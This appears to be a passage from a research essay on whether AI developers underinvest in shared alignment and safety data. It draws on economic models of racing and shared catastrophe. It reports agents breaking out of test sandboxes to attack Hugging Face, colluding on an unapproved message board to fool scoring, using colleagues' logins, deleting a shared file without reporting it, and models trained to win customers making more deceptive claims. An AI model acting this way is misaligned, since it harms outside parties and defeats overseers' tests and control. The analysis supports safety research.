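Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the most extreme one, a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Jones studies how much a society should spend to reduce this risk by any means, counting only the lives of people already alive. The paper doesn't model developers or data.

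A simple version of the calculation multiplies three numbers. Jones assumes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. The risk itself is 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The result is

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%,

so spending should be at least about 1.8% of consumption. A fuller model, run 10 million times with different assumptions, gives an average of 8.1% of GDP a year.

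However, the best amount was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In Jones's main case, making spending one-fifth as effective cuts the best amount to zero. Whether better coverage belongs in such a budget therefore depends on whether it would prevent catastrophes. Experiments on agents so far have mostly tested lesser misconduct, with mixed results.

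Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The paper doesn't calculate what developers would spend if left alone, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe out that value. A 1% risk of catastrophe then costs its owners $10 billion on average. Jones's method puts the value of avoiding the same risk at $100,000 per American, or about $34 trillion for the whole country, 3,400 times as much. With the harm curve from the five-developer example, the best level of coverage would be roughly 58 times what the developer would buy to protect its own value. Its owners and staff also want to stay alive, so they may well spend more than that, though market prices give them no incentive to do so.

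## Does competition widen or narrow the shortfall?

In the five-developer example, developers buy too little coverage because each ignores most of the benefit to the others. Competition can add a second reason to underinvest. If the first developer to reach some level of capability wins most of the market, any safety work that takes time reduces a developer's chance of winning. Suppose a government repaid a developer for every scenario it wrote and shared. The developer would no longer have a reason to free ride, but if building and testing the scenarios delayed its next model by a month, it could still lose to a rival that skipped the work.

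The industry as a whole doesn't bear this loss, because somebody wins the prize whether all the developers take the extra month or none of them does. But no developer can count on the others to take it.

Competition also rewards reliability, so it probably narrows the shortfall for failures that customers notice and widens it for those they don't. Support for this is indirect, because most formal models of the race are about how fast developers move rather than what data they pay for.

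### A prize for speed

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the two pressures in a model of three equal developers. They pass through a dangerous "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all three. If they avoid one, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize. A developer is more likely to win the prize the earlier it finishes relative to the others.

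A month's delay lowers the total hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time. The industry as a whole should accept the delay if the hazard falls by at least r, the monthly rate at which developers discount later profits. A developer in the race accepts it only if the hazard falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)s,

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and s is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each of three developers counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it demands three times the reduction. The second term comes from the prize. With r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and s at one half, the industry's threshold is 0.25%, while the racing developer's is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

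| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Because these figures are inputs, the model can't be used to predict how fast developers will race. It does show that ignoring harm to others would not be enough to bring the time down to 18 months, because without a reward for speed the same developers would take 55 months.

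The share of the added risk attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or 91%. If each developer instead begins by counting all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize afterward accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other, since a developer that counts only a third of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

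In Gan's model, where each new developer brings its own computing power, more developers make the race faster. With two, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each spends 95%, which is everything except the safety share, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and, according to Gan, finds that splitting the industry among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. This second model is closer to the question of coverage because its developers can sacrifice safety to finish first, although each makes that decision only once.

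In Gan's model, a single developer achieves little by slowing down. If one of the three developers slows to the pace that would be best for them all, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A voluntary agreement that lets each company choose its own speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, does not slow the race.

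### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

It seems natural that developers would slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two players, which could be firms or countries, each decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. It is safe with probability p and worth V to whoever deploys it. Deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

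- **Deploying first:** pV − (1 − p)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − p)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Suppose p is 50%, V is 50, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying first is worth −35 and coming second is worth −50, so each player would rather go first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the disaster were ten times worse, with D at 1,000, the payoffs would be −485 and −500, and the advantage of going first would still be 15.

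Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from a V of 20 to a V of 120. Going first beats coming second once V is above 20, but deployment is worthwhile for the player that deploys only once V is above 120. A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 220.

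The result depends heavily on what a player expects its rival to do. Tan compares going first with losing to a rival that deploys an equally dangerous AI. If the rival would also wait, the player would be comparing −35 with zero, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. On the earlier decision whether to race, Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that cooperation can last when the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

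### When rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they advance at any time. Each firm's expectations about its rival are part of the problem. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g, where 1 is either firm's top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the safe level. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

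Whether racing or restraint can last depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the safe level permanently.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both last.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but a permanent race can't.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The lower threshold is the profit growth the firms give up if both hold back, and the upper is what a firm gives up by slowing alone. When the hazard is 0.9, both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but a firm that slowed while its rival raced would earn about 1.5% less than if it raced too. Each firm then does best by matching the other, so shared expectations can settle the outcome.

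When one firm is ahead, restraint means that the leader pauses until the other catches up, and then they advance together. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader doesn't wait, because it would lose too much growth and still be in danger during the pause.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees the other's models only when they go on sale, a year after they are built. A firm that secretly races for that year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. In the middle range of hazard, restraint may collapse once the delay exceeds a certain length. Above the upper threshold, restraint can survive any delay because the danger alone gives each firm enough reason to hold back.

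Fudenberg and Koh therefore identify an assumption that Tan's result needs, rather than contradicting the result. The risk of a shared disaster can deter two rivals if each can see the other holding back and respond if the other stops, but it doesn't deter a player that expects its rival to deploy regardless.

### Can users benefit from choosing among misaligned models?

The best argument for competition depends on customers, who gave the competing businesses in Tsoy's model a reason to invest heavily in safety. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can sometimes do well even if no developer offers a well-aligned model.

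In one example, a doctor consults several medical models, each backed by a different drug company. Each model's goal combines better treatment with a bias toward its sponsor's drug. One company's gain from a biased prescription is another's loss, so averaging the models' goals cancels the biases and leaves exactly the doctor's goal.

More generally, some weighted average of the developers' goals must come within ε of the user's goal for every action and circumstance, apart from a constant difference. In one version of the game, each developer commits to a way of answering, and the user evaluates all the models and picks the best. The user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If we measure success from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 would lower the user's success by at most 0.1.

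If the user ended up with less than that, any developer could win the user over by answering exactly as a perfectly aligned model would. The switch would raise the weighted average of the developers' payoffs, because that average tracks the user's interests. At least one developer would therefore gain by switching, so the original arrangement couldn't last.

To check whether their condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, then score them again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The reworded versions stood in for 100 imperfect attempts to capture the same values. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was about 71%, but a simple unweighted average did worse than the best single version.

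Gaps in coverage are a harder case than sponsored drugs. If no developer's training data covers finding someone else's working login, all their agents may make the same mistake, and no weighted average will correct it. Pooling training data could further weaken the protection that averaging provides, because developers would share the same gaps.

Users also need to know how well each model would serve them on average, which is unrealistic when important failures are rare. And the guarantee covers only users, so if neither they nor the developers care about harm to outsiders, the condition can hold perfectly while outsiders get no protection.

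### Can market prices restrain misaligned agents?

Markets might also restrain agents even if nobody chooses between developers. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing power to AI agents. Each agent can divert some of that power to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing tests without writing the software the firm needs. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unwanted task.

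When agents across the economy divert more, the amount of useful AI work left for production falls. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of AI work earns more profit. Since the agents care about profit, this discourages them from diverting even more.

Shared risk has the opposite effect. When agents divert computing power, they raise the chance of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output. This lowers the profit agents can expect from useful work but doesn't affect their test scores, so they divert more. In one illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents in the same economy can end up diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of their computing power, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

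Pinter asked four language models for more plausible numbers, which are AI-generated estimates rather than measurements. The models' central estimates imply a single outcome, with diversion between 1% and 6.6% and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a shared loss within a year. Two of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied imply a chance of shared loss of about 68% and 83%.

This kind of discipline works only if the agent's misconduct costs the firm money. An agent that uses a colleague's login to finish a job may raise its firm's profit, so a change in wages would not discourage it.

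Pinter's result on verification matters more for coverage. Verification is spending that makes it harder for an agent to get credit for the unwanted task, for example through hidden tests. Without shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much of it, because when all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each owner earns less from its verification than it expected. Once shared risk is included, owners may buy too little or too much, although a small shift in spending from computing power to verification would still make people better off. The firms in this model use agents, and Pinter leaves competition between the developers that supply those agents to future work.

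### Training a model to win customers

Training a model to please customers can also make it behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty customers with different life stories, who each chose between the pitches. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

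"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that simulated customers chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original's about 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The deception figure means that the share of pitches misrepresenting the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the one that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% gained 5.9 points.

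The 14.0% increase is weak evidence. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation three times. Two of the checks gave a rate of 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method, but its sales hardly improved, so the false claims can't have won it many customers.

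The changes on social media are larger but less consistent. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% while its win rate rose by 7.5 points. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method, although its win rate also rose. The researchers repeated the experiments with audiences described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased on average. Disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell slightly.

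The simulated customers seem to have been a reasonable guide to what persuades people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%. But neither group received a product, so nobody could return it, leave a bad review or sue. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from first impressions, without the main penalties for false claims in a market. It also can't show how much developers would spend on safety, because no developer in it makes that choice.

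The experiment suggests how competition could create a gap in training data. The customers' choices showed which pitch was more appealing, but not whether it was true. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material and the model had instructions to be truthful. To learn that this was wrong, the model would need examples in which the more appealing pitch was false and lost. A seller has little reason to pay for such examples unless false claims eventually cost it money.

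### How the race would affect better safety data

In the models by Gan, by Tan, and by Fudenberg and Koh, developers don't choose how much safety data to buy, so we can't use these models to determine whether competition makes developers buy less. Adding that choice to Gan's model wouldn't settle the question, because its developers gain nothing from serving customers and would move the computing power used for customers into safety research. The models can still help predict how developers would respond if better coverage came from elsewhere, such as a shared pool.

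In Gan's model, developers would use part of any improvement in safety research to go faster. Suppose a shared pool of alignment data made each month of safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across several such improvements, going faster cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

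Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers would put the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favors restraint. Return to their example, but let the hazard be 0.6 whenever AI is above the safe level. If safety advances at half of top speed, racing and restraint can both last. If it advances at three quarters of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a permanent race can't last. (If the hazard instead grows steadily with the distance above the safe level, even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.)

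The two models reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no danger at the safe level of capability, so the faster that level rises, the less they lose by staying at it. In Gan's model, every level of capability carries some danger, and with better safety research, another month of delay removes less of it. Which model fits better depends on whether developers can tell where the safe level is. Thin coverage makes that difficult, because they can't test for failures nobody has thought of.

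Shared coverage could also weaken one motive for racing. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a developer has to go first when it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The premium equals the difference between the two AIs' probabilities of being safe, multiplied by the developer's loss in a disaster. If a developer puts its own AI's chance of being safe at 60% and its rival's at 50%, and would lose 100 in a disaster, the premium is 10. Unlike the rest of the payoff from going first, the premium grows with the size of the disaster. Giving the rival the data behind the safety advantage would shrink the premium. Tan doesn't discuss shared data, but this follows from the formula.

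Publishing capability findings would have a much larger effect in Gan's model. If every developer published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Safety data would not have the same effect, because developers with identical scenarios can still race on capabilities. Gan also assumes that contributing to the shared research affects developers only by changing everyone's pace. But scenarios cost money to build, so a requirement to publish them would bring back the free riding in the five-developer example.

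The race makes delay expensive, but not all coverage work causes delay. By Gan's formula, arriving a month late would cut a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the developer would lose about $1.6 billion on average, surely far more than a few hundred scenarios would cost. But a developer can pay people to write credential scenarios while its capability research continues, so the race adds little to the cost of those scenarios. The race matters much more if a test two weeks before launch shows that the agent uses other people's logins. The developer would then have to build the missing environment, retrain the model and test it again while its rivals moved ahead. Competition is therefore most likely to reduce the coverage work that comes last, after tests have shown what the data lack.

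## What do developers actually fund and share?

There appears to be no reliable public figure for what any developer spends on alignment, let alone on covering new situations for agents. Outsiders have counted staff, papers and chips instead. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because nobody has estimated the best level of coverage, and nobody outside the developers knows the current level.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", or a few hundred people. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety worker. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 have "safety" in their job titles and another 200 work on post-training and spend a quarter of their time on alignment. The safety share is 5% by job title and 10% by working time. Neither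 figure would include an outside contractor who writes credential scenarios.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an analysis from January 2026, used a language model to estimate, from the title of each developer publication, the probability that it was about safety. The analysis warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google DeepMind's list came from an index of papers, while the other two lists included posts on company websites. Titles also don't show how much the work cost, so a dataset that took a team a year counts the same as a blog post. Datasets that developers keep private are left out.

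Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power but not how the developer divides it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, based on the electric capacity that the company disclosed for its data centers. One percent of that would be 17,000 chips, which would cost about $260 million a year at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assumed. If the processors were comparable, those chips could do the 13,000 GPU-hours of work behind Minder and colleagues' 51 million comments in about 46 minutes. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from producing text that covers more situations.

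A shortage of cash would not explain underinvestment in shared alignment data, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. At an invented price of $1,000 each, 10,000 hand-built scenarios would cost less than 0.01% of the remaining money. The prospectus itself, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't set a safety budget, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would pay for safety.

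Published grades and plans don't show how much developers spend on alignment data. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. A developer could earn a good grade and publish a plan while funding little coverage in its alignment data.

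### Plenty of research before release, little after

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied which safety problems developers research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 about safety and reliability. After they adjusted for where each paper's authors worked, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities.

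These numbers don't fit the claim that developers neglect safety research in general. The companies' work concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Much of what they publish is on methods, which are probably in better supply than shared data because one large developer may find a method worth funding even if no other developer contributes.

Much less research covers what happens after a model is released. Only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and factual errors. Six company papers fell into a category that combined persuasion, sycophancy, addictive design and reward hacking (satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose). Even among papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt in any depth with models in actual use, according to estimates by two language models.

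The 4% probably understates what companies have published about agents. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they missed papers that used other terms. They also left out system cards, where Anthropic and OpenAI described their agents' use of other people's credentials. And their data end before most of the agent incidents and experiments of the past year and a half.

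The universities' 6% suggests that commercial caution isn't the only obstacle, since academics have no product to protect and should otherwise have written far more about deployed models than the companies did. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics can't get the data. Only companies hold the logs of how people use their models, the internal incident reports and the fine-tuning datasets, and academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication. Even a developer can see only part of how its models are used. According to Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered people using the company's app but not businesses that connect to the model through its programming interface. Many agents run through such interfaces.

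This gap matters for coverage because developers learn from deployment which situations their training data lack. Nobody can write a scenario about an agent finding a route into a payroll system without knowing or guessing that this might happen. Publication may also be declining. Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence that it fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back research for competitive reasons.

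### What other developers can use

Developers do share some safety work. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Some of Anthropic's tests placed the models in simulated agentic tasks. Both companies, and anyone else who read the results, learned about weaknesses that each company's own tests might have missed, but neither company had to share its training data.

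The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers share information more privately. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This information is a club good, since members can share it while excluding others. The agreement seems better suited to attacks and dangerous capabilities than to an agent that uses a colleague's login, and outsiders can't easily judge how much information members exchange.

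Independent researchers have released material that is closer to training data. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took a popular set of coding and command-line tasks and planted a detectable way to cheat in each. If an agent cheats this way, software can record it without a person or another model having to judge. Efroni released all the environments and the records of what the agents did. A developer could train on them, but they would then lose their value as a test.

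Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent succeeded. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of code. They read hundreds of public logs and collected examples of behavior that scores had hidden, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Several prominent benchmarks, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release their logs.

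The largest open source of data on AI misconduct in ordinary use may be a collection of user complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories, which could overlap, and put 43% under overeagerness, 237 reports under unauthorized access and 49 under credential misuse. It rated 121 of the incidents severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many sessions went well. But a developer looking for situations to cover could start with the 49 reports of credential misuse.

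| Resource | Who can use it | Does it cover agents? | What a developer can get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | Anyone | Yes, with some adaptation | A way to generate tests, with sample scenarios |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 cross-tests | Anyone, for the published results | In part | Known weak points |
| Frontier Model Forum exchanges | Members | Probably mainly security threats | Warnings |
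| Efroni's benchmark | Anyone | Yes | Environments and logs |
| Logs from SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench | Anyone | Yes | Examples of conduct during tests |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Anyone | Yes | Ideas for scenarios |

None of these resources combines a verified incident from real use with an environment where another agent could face the same choice. Efroni's environments are ready to use, but their temptations are artificial. The user reports describe real temptations, but a developer would have to build everything else.

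### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The agents were looking for ways to fool the test's scoring software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own.

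OpenAI researchers gave more detail in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, summarizes a report of the talk. The trouble began in early May, when agents struggling with their tasks left notes for one another in an internal code repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and handed work to each other. The public therefore learned of the attack about ten weeks after the first notes, although OpenAI may not have known about the notes for most of that time. The research groups METR and Redwood later published an independent assessment, which Wilson (2026), in *What I learned from cheating clankers*, lists alongside OpenAI's account.

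Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed break-ins during tests in late July, and Meta followed about a week later. In Meta's case, Nolan reports, a testing company called Irregular had misconfigured the environment, accidentally giving the model internet access. The model found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular said this was the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed.

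The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave two models internet access and turned off important cybersecurity safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, so they aren't 19 independent examples.

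These accounts contain enough detail for another developer to write useful scenarios without OpenAI's or Meta's logs. One scenario could give an agent a task it can't finish offline and a network connection left open by mistake. Another could place notes from other agents, including part of an exploit, in a shared repository.

Turning the original incidents into data would take much more than a summary. Kirgis and colleagues point out that to classify reward hacking, an analyst needs the agent's full instructions and constraints and a record of its actions. Recreating the Hugging Face attack would also require the tools, the failed attempts and the messages that came before it. A summary identifies the situation to cover, but the developer still has to pay to recreate it. Better data is also only one remedy. Training might teach an agent to stop when it finds an open network connection, but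 whoever runs the test can also close the connection.

The dates suggest a limit to voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first made the attack public, and the break-ins all had outside victims who might have spoken up. Developers face less pressure to disclose misconduct that stays inside their own systems. They sometimes report it anyway, as Anthropic did with the misplaced GitHub token, but outsiders can't tell what share of such cases developers report.

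Anthropic's and Meta's similar misconfigurations also suggest that a quick private warning could be valuable. Whether one would have helped here depends on when each test took place, and the order of the disclosures doesn't show when that was.

### How far apart developers' agents are

If developers shared most of what they know about alignment, their agents should behave fairly similarly. But the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows very large differences between agents. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

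| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently learned to prevent a kind of misconduct that some competitors haven't, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge or data stays inside firms.

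However, the differences within firms are also large. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a gap of about 55 points, compared with 62 points for the whole table. Google can reuse its own safety data without anyone's permission, so a lack of sharing between companies can't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash did so much worse than Gemini 4. The models may differ in size, in how strongly their training rewarded finishing tasks, or in how much time the company spent correcting them. The tracker measures only conduct, so it can't separate these causes from differences in training data coverage.

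The AI Security Institute found smaller differences on cybersecurity tests, where it counted any banned shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, which gives results for 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models were older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table and the tasks were different.

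The kinds of cheating may be more informative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around their sandbox restrictions. The institute concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, so capability alone doesn't explain it. If each developer's agents tend to fail in their own way, each developer's records probably contain cases that are rare in the others' records. Pooling is most useful under those conditions.

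Developers might also have data to trade. Gray Swan tests whether attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, and Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Google could plausibly offer data on such attacks in return for data on cheating.

Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its charts and data but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A developer can therefore learn that its agent often cheats, but it doesn't get the scenarios that might correct the behavior. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and also sells developers private evaluations, which may give them more detailed feedback. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

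### Free riding, legal risk or lack of effort?

Developers might hold back safety data because they are waiting for others to contribute, because releasing it could lead to lawsuits or help attackers, or because nobody has made the effort to prepare it. Strauss and colleagues attribute the secrecy around logs to litigation risk and competitive pressure. Detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which companies don't want to publicize. They infer this explanation from companies' incentives and don't test it against others.

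If developers are free riding, they should commission fewer credential scenarios of their own after somebody releases a large set. Researchers could look for a drop in hiring in the daily archive of Anthropic and OpenAI job postings in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, although they would miss work that goes to contractors. They could also ask whether developers would contribute if their rivals had to do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking roughly this position on a set of measures called "Pacing the Frontier". In this reading, the company would host outside evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. That could reflect free riding, but we would also expect it from a developer that is willing to pay for safety and afraid of falling behind.

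If legal or security risk is the main obstacle to sharing, developers should be willing to release invented scenarios while keeping their logs private. The logs of the Hugging Face attack may contain working exploits, and customer logs contain private information, but an invented scenario about a stray login contains neither. Developers should also be willing to release more logs if the law protects them from being sued over the contents. If they withhold even the invented scenarios, they must have another reason.

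If developers share little data because they haven't put in the effort, a little practical help should make a big difference. An outside funder could test this by paying engineers to remove private information from data and document it, offering this help to some teams before others, and comparing what each group released. Kirgis and colleagues note that free software already supports standard formats for agents' logs, so some of the work has become easier. If developers adopt those formats and still release almost nothing, lack of effort becomes a weaker explanation.

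A developer may also withhold data that are harmless and ready to release because they would help a competitor. This differs from free riding, since the developer has already paid for the data. The clearest test would be who gets access. A developer that shares its scenarios with universities and government testers, but forbids them to pass the scenarios on to rivals, is probably protecting a commercial advantage. One that refuses everybody may be worried about legal risk, or may never have prepared the data for outside use.

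## What could public money, liability and insurance do?

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, can make a developer take harm to others into account, but it doesn't reward the developer for the benefits its work gives rivals. A subsidy can make up for both causes of underinvestment because it lowers the price of data coverage. Taxpayers bear the cost, though, and someone has to decide which data qualify.

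In the five-developer example, coverage costs 1 per unit, self-interested developers buy 9 units, and 49 would be best. Once the pool holds 49 units, another unit is worth 100/50², or 0.04, to any single developer. To reach 49 units through a subsidy alone, a government would have to pay 96% of the price. If developers also lost 64% of their gain to rivalry, it would have to pay 98.6%.

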